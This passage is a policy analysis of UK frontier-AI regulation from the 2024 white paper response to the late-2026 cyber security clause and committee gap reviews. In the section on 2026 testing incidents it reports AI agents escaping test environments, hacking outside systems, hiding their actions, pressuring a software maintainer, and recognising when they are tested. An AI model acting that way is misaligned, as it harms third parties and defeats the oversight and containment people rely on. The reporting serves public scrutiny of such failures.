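Lawyers who summarised the February 2024 response for businesses disagreed about whether the government had announced any binding duties on AI developers.

### Had the government announced new rules?

According to RPC's *UK Government publishes response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024), a law firm's briefing, businesses developing highly capable general-purpose AI "will be subject to targeted binding requirements". Financial Institutions News' *Government publishes response to AI Regulation White Paper* (2024), a legal bulletin, reported on the day of publication that the government "proposes to impose" these requirements.

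Other lawyers thought little had changed. Osborne Clarke wrote in its *UK Regulatory Outlook February 2024* that the government had reasserted that "there will be no new AI legislation for the UK". Taylor Wessing (2024) told clients that the overall strategy was the same as before. Mayer Brown (2024) explained the government's case for duties on developers but stressed that binding requirements "are not yet being imposed".

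The text does not support RPC's reading. Ministers wrote that they "would consider" binding measures under certain conditions, while RPC's "will be subject to" implies that they had already decided. Financial Institutions News was closer, because the UK government did write that "our proposals introduce accountability, governance, and oversight for these developers". But these were ideas for the design of a law that ministers had not decided to introduce.

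Osborne Clarke was right that no Bill was on the way, but its wording could mislead a client planning several years ahead, because the government had also written that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required across all jurisdictions".

The most accurate readings fell between these two. Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation* describes "a potential change in direction" on general-purpose AI. Deloitte's *The UK's framework for AI regulation* (2024) says the approach is largely unchanged but future legislation is likely to be needed. Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* explains that binding requirements, if introduced, would fill a gap in existing regulation and apply to very few organisations.

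The disagreement had only a limited effect on the lawyers' advice. RPC suggested that companies keep track of the government's plans and review their risk management, and Mayer Brown suggested preparing for more scrutiny from regulators. Both firms also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which was a more immediate concern for anyone selling AI in Europe.

The government's own descriptions also varied. In April, Donelan wrote in reply to a House of Lords committee that binding requirements on the most powerful systems "may be required", which made a law sound less likely than the February prediction had. On 16 May, Donelan (2024) told the same committee that ministers would have to "consider" the possible harm to innovation and competition before they introduced a law. This condition was easier to meet than the February one, which required ministers to be "confident" that the harm would not be undue.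 Ministers may not have intended either change, but a developer trying to predict its legal duties could not be sure.

### What the companies welcomed

The UK government included eight outside endorsements in its press notice on 6 February. Four came from companies, and none of the four mentioned binding requirements.

Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called for "responsible and flexible regulation". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, praised ministers for keeping an agile approach based on principles and context. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind welcomed the plan to rely on centrally supported specialist regulators, and particularly to give them extra resources. John Boumphrey of Amazon came closest to endorsing new rules by supporting "efforts to establish guardrails for AI", though guardrails can be voluntary. He also asked for an innovation-friendly and internationally coordinated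 approach.

The companies therefore endorsed the part of the policy that gave them no new duties, so ministers could not fairly cite their statements as industry support for binding rules. Nor do the statements show that the companies opposed such duties, since the government chose which ones to publish and each was only a few sentences long.

Donelan's foreword to the response named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the UK's approach, but she was describing the March 2023 white paper, which had not proposed any new legal obligations for them.

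Julian David, the chief executive of techUK, also concentrated on the existing framework. He welcomed the government's commitment to a "pro-innovation and pro-safety" approach and asked it to move faster in paying regulators the promised money, getting the central team running and finding gaps in the system. The Advertising Association's *Comment on the Government's Response to the AI White Paper Consultation* supports the principles and asks for well-resourced regulators that coordinate their work.

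In the press notice, two research organisations gave the clearest support for legislation. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the "firm recognition that new legislation will be needed". Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was pleased that ministers had acknowledged a gap in the rules on how companies develop and release the systems that use the most compute.

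British start-ups were relaxed, according to Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024). Kir Nuthi of the Startup Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the government's focus on regulators' capacity, international coordination and lower barriers to research. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, found the balance "reassuring", and warned that overregulating narrow uses of AI, such as helping doctors read mammograms, would be disastrous.

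The proposed duties would not have affected that kind of product, because the government had left narrow models to existing regulators. Most start-ups had little reason to worry about a law for the few companies that could afford to build the most powerful general-purpose models. Sifted thought Stability AI was one of a handful of British companies that might have to comply. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, praised the plan to train regulators but did not comment specifically on binding requirements. The start-ups' calm is therefore poor evidence of how developers would have reacted to a Bill.

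### Calls to legislate sooner

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited ministers with strengthening their original approach, but called it "all eyes, no hands". Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the institute, thought the government had become good at watching for risks but had not given itself the powers or money to prevent them. The £10 million promised to regulators was far less than the hundreds of millions Britain spends each year on safety in other critical industries.

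Birtwistle believed that voluntary commitments left the public dependent on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, and that only legally binding rules would make developers and deployers comply. He also objected to waiting until companies stopped cooperating or until there was a scandal like the one at the Post Office, which had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers based on evidence from faulty accounting software. Passing a law would take a year or more, about as long as ChatGPT and similar systems had taken to go from a niche research area to record-breaking popularity.

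The institute wanted binding legislation as soon as possible, but its statement did not list particular duties. Its concerns extended beyond frontier developers. It complained that nobody would be accountable for AI's effects in areas without a dedicated regulator, including workplaces and the government's tax and benefits offices. It also objected to a data protection Bill then before Parliament, which it thought would weaken safeguards when computers make important decisions about people.

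Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' digital economy spokesman in the House of Lords, was mainly concerned with enforcement. He said in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* that the regulators had "no teeth" because technology companies did not have to follow their guidelines. He also thought that businesses adopting AI wanted to know at once which rules they would have to follow, and that Britain was falling behind as standards converged under the EU's AI Act.

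This is an argument for making regulators' guidance enforceable, which would affect many more companies than the law the government had outlined. Clement-Jones expected little from the paper and predicted that people would forget it within about a week.

The most specific demands came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had praised the government in the press notice. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson recommend immediate legal duties to report training runs above a set threshold, give regular updates on risk assessments and provide access to models. The last duty would give AISI a legal basis for its access.

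They argue that voluntary agreements might break down over time and could also make the government too deferential to the companies. Deference is a risk even when every company cooperates, because testers who need a company's permission to see its next model have a reason not to criticise the last one too harshly.

Whittlestone and colleagues also suggest that the government could avoid the long wait for a full AI Bill by looking for powers in existing law or using secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers Parliament has already given them. The United States had used an existing defence law to require reports from AI companies. Whittlestone and colleagues do not identify a British law that would allow the same thing, so this route might not have been available.

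They had inside knowledge of the policy because Whittlestone worked one day a week as an adviser in Donelan's department. This makes their complaint about delay harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the government's plans, but it also makes their praise for its direction less independent.

Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought the government lacked urgency. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*, he predicted that AI companies would face no new legal obligations before the general election, and that the next government would need months to decide what to do. He expected a delay of a couple of years, after which Britain would probably have to follow American and European rules.

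### Objections to the focus on frontier AI

Some critics thought ministers were already paying too much attention to the most powerful models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, four days before the government's response. After hearing from 41 expert witnesses and reviewing more than 900 pages of written evidence, the committee supported the government's overall approach but concluded that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

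The committee supported this with a timeline. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a taskforce meant to build Britain's own AI capability and encourage people to use safe models. By September it had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to emphasise its work on risk. That summer it also disbanded the AI Council, which advised on the growth and use of AI, and the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had entered "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

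The committee's objection was partly commercial. It thought Britain could not lead on AI safety for long without a strong industry and universities, because people often learn the skills needed to test models by building them. Without that base, the country might end up depending on a few foreign companies.

The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said its work was still balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed. Hogarth, AISI's chair, thought the national security risks were urgent and should come first. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, accepted that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. In April the government pointed to its spending on computing, skills and research. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, welcomed this in a letter to Donelan on 2 May, but noted that ministers had conceived many of the initiatives before the shift the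 committee criticised.

The committee in effect thought that ministers were paying too much attention to frontier AI, but it still wanted more legal regulation of it. It recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models and called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It considered a catastrophe unlikely within three years but could not rule one out, and feared that a government without legal powers would be unable to respond if a dangerous capability suddenly appeared.

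This position is reasonably consistent, because a narrow duty to test need not take up much of a government's time once it is in force, while a large programme of summits and research can occupy ministers without binding any company. The committee also recognised that it was difficult to time a law well. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag, looked misguided in hindsight. But the law did not make drivers wear seat belts until 1983, although they were invented in 1885.

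Peers also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Developers of open and closed models were competing for favourable regulation, and expensive safety requirements could protect large companies from new rivals. The committee therefore wanted competition to be an explicit aim of AI policy and stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest in Donelan's department and AISI.

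The government replied that AISI's researchers had to declare their interests. Stowell thought this was not enough, because even an unfounded impression of closeness to technology companies could damage public trust. Donelan answered on 16 May that AISI gave the government its own technical expertise and would not decide regulation. She added that its team included people who had worked at leading AI companies. Their experience makes AISI better at testing models, but it is also one reason for the committee's concern.

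The sharpest disagreement was over copyright. Stowell called the government's record "inadequate and deteriorating", and contrasted the roughly £400 million set aside for AISI with a failed series of roundtables on copyright. She wanted ministers to update the law and to say whether they supported applying the principle of copyright to large language models. The government had declined to take a position while cases were before the courts. Stowell replied that this reluctance amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices", and that ministers could announce plans to clarify the law without interfering in those cases.

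Donelan accepted that the law might need clarifying, but did not promise to change it. She had agreed with her American counterpart to discuss how AI companies could be more open about the copyrighted works they used. The transparency duty suggested in February might have helped some authors and musicians, but only against developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. A company that trained a specialised music generator on copyrighted songs would not have been covered.

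People concerned about work and discrimination had a similar complaint. Computer Weekly's *UK government responds to AI whitepaper consultation* cites an earlier Ada Lovelace Institute study, which found that no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and that oversight of education and policing was uneven. The February response did not propose to fill these gaps. BCS, the professional body for computing, wanted AI professionals to register and answer to clear standards, much as doctors do.

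### The Commons committee's verdict

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more willing to let ministers wait. In August 2023 it had called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" that autumn, partly because the government expected to legislate for a duty on regulators. It warned that failing to introduce a bill then could delay any new law until late 2025, but the government did not introduce one.

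Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed the February 2024 response. In the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, he approved of the planned review of regulators' powers and the government's acceptance that AI-specific legislation might be necessary. He told PoliticsHome that Britain should not blindly follow the EU, which he thought was legislating before it knew exactly what it needed.

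The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called a general election. PPA's *New report* (2024), from the magazine publishers' trade body, notes that Parliament dissolved two days later. The committee concluded that the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing laws and voluntary commitments proved insufficient, and it did not condemn the decision to wait. This was close to ministers' position in February, although the committee wanted them to be much clearer about their criteria.

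The report was harsher about whether the existing system could work in the meantime. If the 14 regulators asked to publish AI plans shared the £10 million equally, each would receive roughly £714,000, which the committee calculated was about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. A company's turnover is a poor guide to what its regulator needs, but £714,000 would not pay for many specialists or a long dispute with a large developer.

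The government had agreed to look for gaps in regulators' powers, but the committee pointed out that, after the delay, Parliament could no longer fill any gaps before the election. The committee was also concerned by reports that AISI had struggled to get access to some models before their release.

In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Clark says the next government should be ready to legislate "quickly" if regulators lack the powers they need. His advice gave officials another reason to start drafting early.

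### Labour's alternative

The Labour Party wanted to give existing commitments legal force without waiting for companies to break them. It had promised binding rules before the February response came out, as LBC reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, criticised Sunak for warning the public about grave risks to national security and then refusing to rush into regulation.

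By February 2024 Labour had a more detailed plan. According to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*, companies would have to tell the government if they planned to develop AI above a certain level of capability. They would also have to conduct safety tests with "independent oversight" and share the results with officials. Developers cannot always predict capabilities, so the duty to notify the government would probably have to rely on planned training compute instead.

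When the government published its response, Matt Rodda, Labour's spokesman on AI, welcomed the information but said that ministers still had no plan to legislate. Kyle then cited the paper to criticise them. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records him telling the House of Commons on 21 February that, according to the government, every country will need "mandatory reporting of frontier AI", and that the United States and the EU had already introduced it. He asked why Donelan was waiting for a Labour government to keep the country safe.

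Kyle overstated the government's position. The government had predicted unspecified "mandatory measures" in future, and had mentioned reporting only as something countries such as the United States were beginning to explore. The EU was also still finalising its law, as Rodda had said two weeks earlier. Donelan replied that she would take no lectures from the opposition and that Britain had the world's first institute testing models before release, but she did not mention either point. Her reply did not answer Kyle's question about compulsion, because AISI could test only what companies agreed to share.

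During the election campaign, Kyle presented the plan as modest. In a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June, he said that Labour would require frontier developers to release their safety data, and would legislate for standards "already in the voluntary code" without disrupting it (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). Such a law should change little for companies that were keeping their promises, and would mainly affect those that stopped keeping them or had never made any.

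He also promised to put AISI "on a statutory footing". This would make it harder for a later government to close the institute, but Parliament would have to separately grant testers the power to demand access to a model.

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024, with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle took over Donelan's department the next day.

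## What became of the promised next steps

In its February 2024 response, the UK government promised four steps on highly capable general-purpose AI. It would discuss possible measures with experts in summer 2024, publish a series of discussion papers, and update *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, its 2023 guide to companies' safety practices. It would also report by the end of 2024 on its work on new responsibilities for developers.

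The general election cut this programme short. Parliament dissolved on 30 May, less than four months after the response came out, and British governments by convention avoid starting new policies during a campaign. Sunak's ministers left office in early July, with most of the summer still to come and almost six months before the deadline for the report on developers' responsibilities. Officials keep their jobs when a government changes, so some of the conversations with experts may have gone ahead. But Labour ministers had no obligation to finish the programme. They also had less use for it, because it was meant to help ministers decide whether to legislate, and Labour had already told voters that it would.

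At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had already promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks and follow several other practices from the guide. Those promises partly served the purpose of an updated guide, but a new edition could have explained in more detail how to carry out the practices.

In January 2025, Labour ministers addressed the subject of the missing report, telling the Commons science committee that they intended to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Developers still did not know which models a law would cover or what it would require.

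### What Labour promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Once in office, ministers were more cautious in their wording. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out their plans for the new session of Parliament, they said they would seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models.

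With this wording, the government promised only to try, and it can still decide that no legislation is appropriate. The speech also named no AI bill. It did name a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but at the time that seemed to have little to do with frontier AI.

Labour kept the main idea of the February 2024 response, a law that would apply to a few companies based on how powerful their models are. But it dropped the five conditions for legislating, including the one about voluntary measures, and proposed a law while companies were still cooperating.

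Labour's manifesto described the models by their power and did not mention generality, so its description could include a very advanced model that worked only in biology. Sunak's ministers had left such models to existing regulators. The manifesto did not say how to measure power, and it listed no duties.

### The bill that did not come

Labour did not introduce an AI bill in its first session. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, for the next session. The plan tied a fairly narrow measure on a few developers to a copyright dispute that the previous government had failed to settle.

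The next session opened in May 2026, and the King's Speech again contained no AI bill. Ministers instead announced a "regulating for growth" Bill to let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", supervised trials under relaxed rules. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander responded on 4 June by asking when the government would launch its consultation on AI regulation, which ministers had still not begun. That day, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had wanted stronger enforcement in 2024, called the AI bill a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation".

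Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not at first explain the change either. Lord Harper, a Conservative who supports regulation by sector, asked her to use the debate's remaining seven minutes to give the reasons. She said that AI was a general-purpose technology, that existing regulators understood their own sectors, including consumer risks and competition, and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already applied to some uses of AI. The government therefore believed that it should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use".

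Sunak's ministers had said much the same about most AI systems, but they had wanted an exception for the most powerful models because those had so many uses. Lloyd treated that range of uses as a reason to rely on sector regulators. By saying "most", she left room for an exception, but she did not propose one.

Lord Watson, another Labour peer, objected that the most serious risks arise during development. He cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, and said a less careful company might have released it. A regulator of hospitals or banks would also have little involvement with a model that no hospital or bank had yet used, even if someone could steal it from the developer.

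Lord Young, a Conservative, drew the opposite lesson from the same model. Anthropic had given it to AISI for a safety evaluation, which he thought showed that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. But one company's cooperation is weak evidence of what its competitors will do. He also feared that more rules would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. The debate was about a law covering every business that uses AI, and his objection to such a law is reasonable. It is much weaker against duties that apply only to a handful of the largest developers.

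Alexander suggested that the government was also hesitating for fear of impeding growth, citing Europe as a place where regulation had damaged innovation. Lloyd herself did not accept that there was a trade-off between regulation and growth.

The sector-based part of the 2024 programme lasted better than the part about developers. In January 2026, ministers wrote to 19 regulators to ask for plans on AI, much as Donelan had done two years earlier. This time the emphasis was on how regulators would enable "safe AI-powered innovation" rather than on how they were dealing with AI.

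Labour had also not kept Kyle's promise to establish AISI in law. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned in the same debate that a future government could close the institute or change its purpose overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill did not win a place in the ballot for members' own bills. Lloyd said that the government was proud of AISI, which had by then tested more than 30 models, and would give it the funding it needed. She did not say that the government would establish it in law.

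### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

By autumn 2026, Andy Burnham had become Labour leader and prime minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had joined the Cabinet. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan told a Labour conference event he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

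John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer in Britain needs permission to train a model on other people's copyrighted work, and getting it for the huge amounts of text involved would be difficult and expensive. But the usual consequence of training without permission is a civil claim from the copyright owners. For a developer that can pay damages or buy licences, that is very different from a legal ban on training.

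Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. People in Britain can use a model trained abroad, and criminals can use it against them. Narayan's argument may show that a British law on training would cover few companies, but it is a poor argument against regulating foreign models that people use in Britain.

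### The October 2026 clause

Ministers soon considered a smaller way to legislate. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the country could not "rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He was considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with cyber-attacks that use AI and with AI systems that escape human control. In a press release that day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

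The Bill would update the 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems behind essential services, such as health care, energy and drinking water. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), an organisation under these rules would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Some would then have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed.

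In June, Lloyd had told peers that the Bill deliberately avoided singling out the risks of particular technologies so that it would stay up to date. Four months later, her colleagues wanted provisions specifically about AI. Narayan said that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions. He was particularly interested in near misses. If an AI agent tried to break into a hospital's computers and failed, for example, the hospital might have no disruption to report, but other hospitals could learn from the attempt.

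The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, a week after saying it was considering the matter. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Ministers would consult the industry and set the details later through secondary legislation.

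Smith (2026), an opponent of the amendment, describes the powers more dramatically in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith writes that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, because officials investigating why an AI system attacked a power company may well need to examine the system and question its developer. But governments can use broad powers for more than the purpose ministers give, so much depends on the secondary legislation.

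On Smith's reading, an AI developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. The Bill lets regulators designate a supplier as critical when a failure at the supplier could seriously disrupt an essential service. A modest model that helps run the electricity grid might therefore bring its developer under the rules, but building a powerful model would not be enough by itself.

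This extends the context-based approach up the supply chain to the developer. It would fill part of the gap that Sunak's ministers had found, because a regulator could deal directly with the company that trained a model. It would also cover companies abroad, which the ministers had left undecided. Enforcement could still be difficult. Smith points out that the law might also cover the developer of an open-weight model. Such a developer may not know that a British energy company is using its model, and may have no British business for a regulator to penalise.

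| | February 2024 response | Labour's 2024 promises | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | The few that build highly capable general-purpose AI | The few that build the most powerful models | Those that supply essential services, including from abroad, on Smith's reading |
| Which risks | Misuse, bias, loss of control and others | Not specified | Cyber security incidents involving AI |
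| Duties or powers | Ideas including transparency, risk management and testing | Binding requirements, without details | Inspection, testing and sanctions, according to Smith |
| Before legislating | Five conditions to satisfy | No conditions | No conditions; consultation on the details afterwards |
| Legal form | No bill | No bill | Amendment to a bill already in Parliament |

The clause was stronger than the 2024 proposals in that ministers had put actual powers before Parliament, but it dealt with far fewer dangers. A cyber security law is not an obvious way to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon, or to find bias in a model that employers use to choose staff. It also would not give authors a right to know whether a developer had trained a model on their books.

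Smith calls the clause the British state's first chance to regulate AI since the technology became widely available. That is an exaggeration, because data protection and consumer law already apply to AI developers. Smith also worries that the new powers could delay Britain's access to foreign models.

### Late scrutiny

The complaint about how ministers introduced the clause on AI is harder to dismiss, because the government tabled it after the Bill had passed the Commons and begun detailed examination in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official list of the Bill's papers, shows that ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs examined it in committee in February 2026 and passed it on 16 June. The Lords committee that checks what powers a bill gives to ministers reported on it in July, and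 peers began their detailed examination on 1 September.

Smith expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity to scrutinise it, but MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Business Quarter reports that the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. These late stages give members much less time than a committee has to question experts and go through a clause line by line. Parliament will also have little control over the details set in secondary legislation, which it can usually accept or reject but not amend.

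The Bill's slow progress supports Donelan's warning in 2023 that a British law takes about a year to pass. Ministers announced the Bill in July 2024 and introduced it 16 months later, and more than a year after that it had still not passed. Narayan avoided most of that delay by adding a clause to a bill that was nearly finished, but the clause did not get proper scrutiny. A separate bill on frontier developers, introduced in Labour's first year, could have avoided the delay and been properly scrutinised.

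### An international code first

At the start of December 2026, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law, and Britain had no dedicated law for developers of the most powerful models, only advice from ministers. In October, the Cabinet Office had published Narayan's message to those developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No regulator had a general power under British law to enforce that advice.

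The government was more ambitious internationally. Breese reports that Burnham told the Labour conference he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to put AI "centre stage" in 2027. He wanted this to lead to a new global code to capture AI's benefits while being "clear-eyed about its risks".

The G20 is a good place to start because it includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Common rules would give companies less reason to move their work to countries with weaker ones. Each government would also need a way to check that developers elsewhere were following the code. Narayan said in October that Britain would explore how its expertise in computer hardware could help verify claims about how companies develop and run AI systems.

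But the G20 works by consensus and cannot pass laws. Its members would have to agree on a code in a year when American and Chinese companies are competing intensely, and the code would bind those companies only if governments then wrote it into national law. Even if Burnham gets his agreement, Parliament may still have to pass the kind of bill Labour promised in 2024.

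## Checking the conditions against events since 2024

Labour ministers never adopted the five conditions in paragraph 76, so no government has said whether they now hold. The conditions are still a fair test of the case for a law, because ministers' reasons for not passing one in late 2026 were much the same as in 2024. They thought existing regulators could deal with most AI and that a law might do more harm than good.

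### Safeguards and the 2026 testing incidents

Ministers' first question in 2024 was whether existing precautions were still adequate. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI model escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

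Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

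AISI had its own incident that July, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that no harm resulted. After the incident, AISI staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, even though it often described attacking as harmful when testers asked it separately.

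Within a few months, several leading developers and the government's own testing body, AISI, failed to keep models inside their test environments, which is one of the most basic precautions. A law on developers would not have corrected AISI's mistake. But it is hard to argue that current practice is good enough when specialists in handling dangerous models can lose control of a test.

There is some evidence on the other side. AISI ran its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would have met more obstacles. The companies also responded. Anthropic published its own assessment of AISI's incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without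 live internet access. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test and might not carry over to real work.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave Burnham their own assessment on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and he read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable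 systems.

That warning is mostly about future models, whereas paragraph 76 is about the present. But a law takes time to pass, so ministers should judge whether today's safeguards will be adequate for the models that exist when it takes effect.

Burnham also told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that forced some of its services offline. This is weaker support for duties on frontier developers, because criminals may be using older models that anyone can download, and the count depends on victims noticing that AI was involved and reporting it.

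The first condition is almost certainly met. Narayan came close to accepting this in September, when he said that the risks had grown and that testing was not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). A minister could still deny that the condition is met by arguing that the remaining risk is tolerable, since no British government has defined how much risk is too much.

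### The committee's ten gaps

The government also had to identify targeted interventions that would reduce the risks. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did much of this work in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. A month earlier, it had questioned employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, most of which correspond to something ministers had suggested in February 2024.

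| Gap in the committee's report | What it means in practice | Closest idea from February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harm and risk | Nobody has set a limit on the risk a model may pose | Thresholds for which models to cover, but no limit on risk |
| Access to models | AISI cannot demand a model | New powers for regulators, without details |
| Independent verification | No outsider has to check a developer's safety claims | Risk assessments before release, with no assessor named |
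| Internal use, training and containment | A company can use a dangerous model itself before anyone else knows of it | Questions about when to pause development |
| Safety evidence before release | A developer can launch a model without first making a case that it is safe | Tests and risk assessments before release |
| Incident reporting | A developer can keep a dangerous failure to itself | None |
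| Power to stop | No public body can halt a release on safety grounds | Permits and licences |
| Irreversible release | A developer can publish a model's weights whatever its tests find | Controls on open release, based on test results |
| Liability and redress | Victims may have no claim against the developer | Changes to civil and criminal liability |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who warn of dangers lack sufficient protection | None, though governance duties might have covered it |

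The summer's incidents help explain the gaps that have no clear counterpart in the 2024 proposals. When a model misbehaves inside a company, the public may learn of it only if the company or an employee reveals it. The committee's ten gaps do not include disclosure of training data, which ministers had suggested in 2024. The committee was looking at safety and security, so it had less reason to address the copyright dispute.

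The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought filling the gaps might require combining five approaches. Parliament would pass targeted rules for known risks and place a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm. People would gain digital rights, with remedies when a company breached them. Using a model to cause harm would become a crime, and the UK would work towards an international convention on AI safety.

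The general duty is the most interesting of these because it answers the government's earlier worry that a detailed law would soon be out of date. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974. They must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and Parliament did not have to list every hazard. An AI developer with such a duty would have to deal with a new danger as soon as the danger was reasonably foreseeable. But the developer might not know whether it had done enough until a regulator or a court decided. The duty would be "targeted", as paragraph 76 required, only if the law confined it to a few companies.

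Making misuse a crime would add less, because hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes. It would also punish the user without changing the developer's precautions.

A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of what these rules would control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a proposed US framework in June for relying on "measurement and definitions that do not exist". There is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or a model's ability to help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The framework left a US government body to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would measure. The institute also noted that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

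This is a serious problem for a licence, which needs a standard to apply. It matters much less for a power to inspect models or for protecting whistleblowers. Incident reporting falls in between because it depends on how an incident is defined, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues of the EU's duty. British lawmakers could reduce the difficulty by naming some events that must be reported whether or not anyone is harmed, such as a model leaving its test environment without permission.

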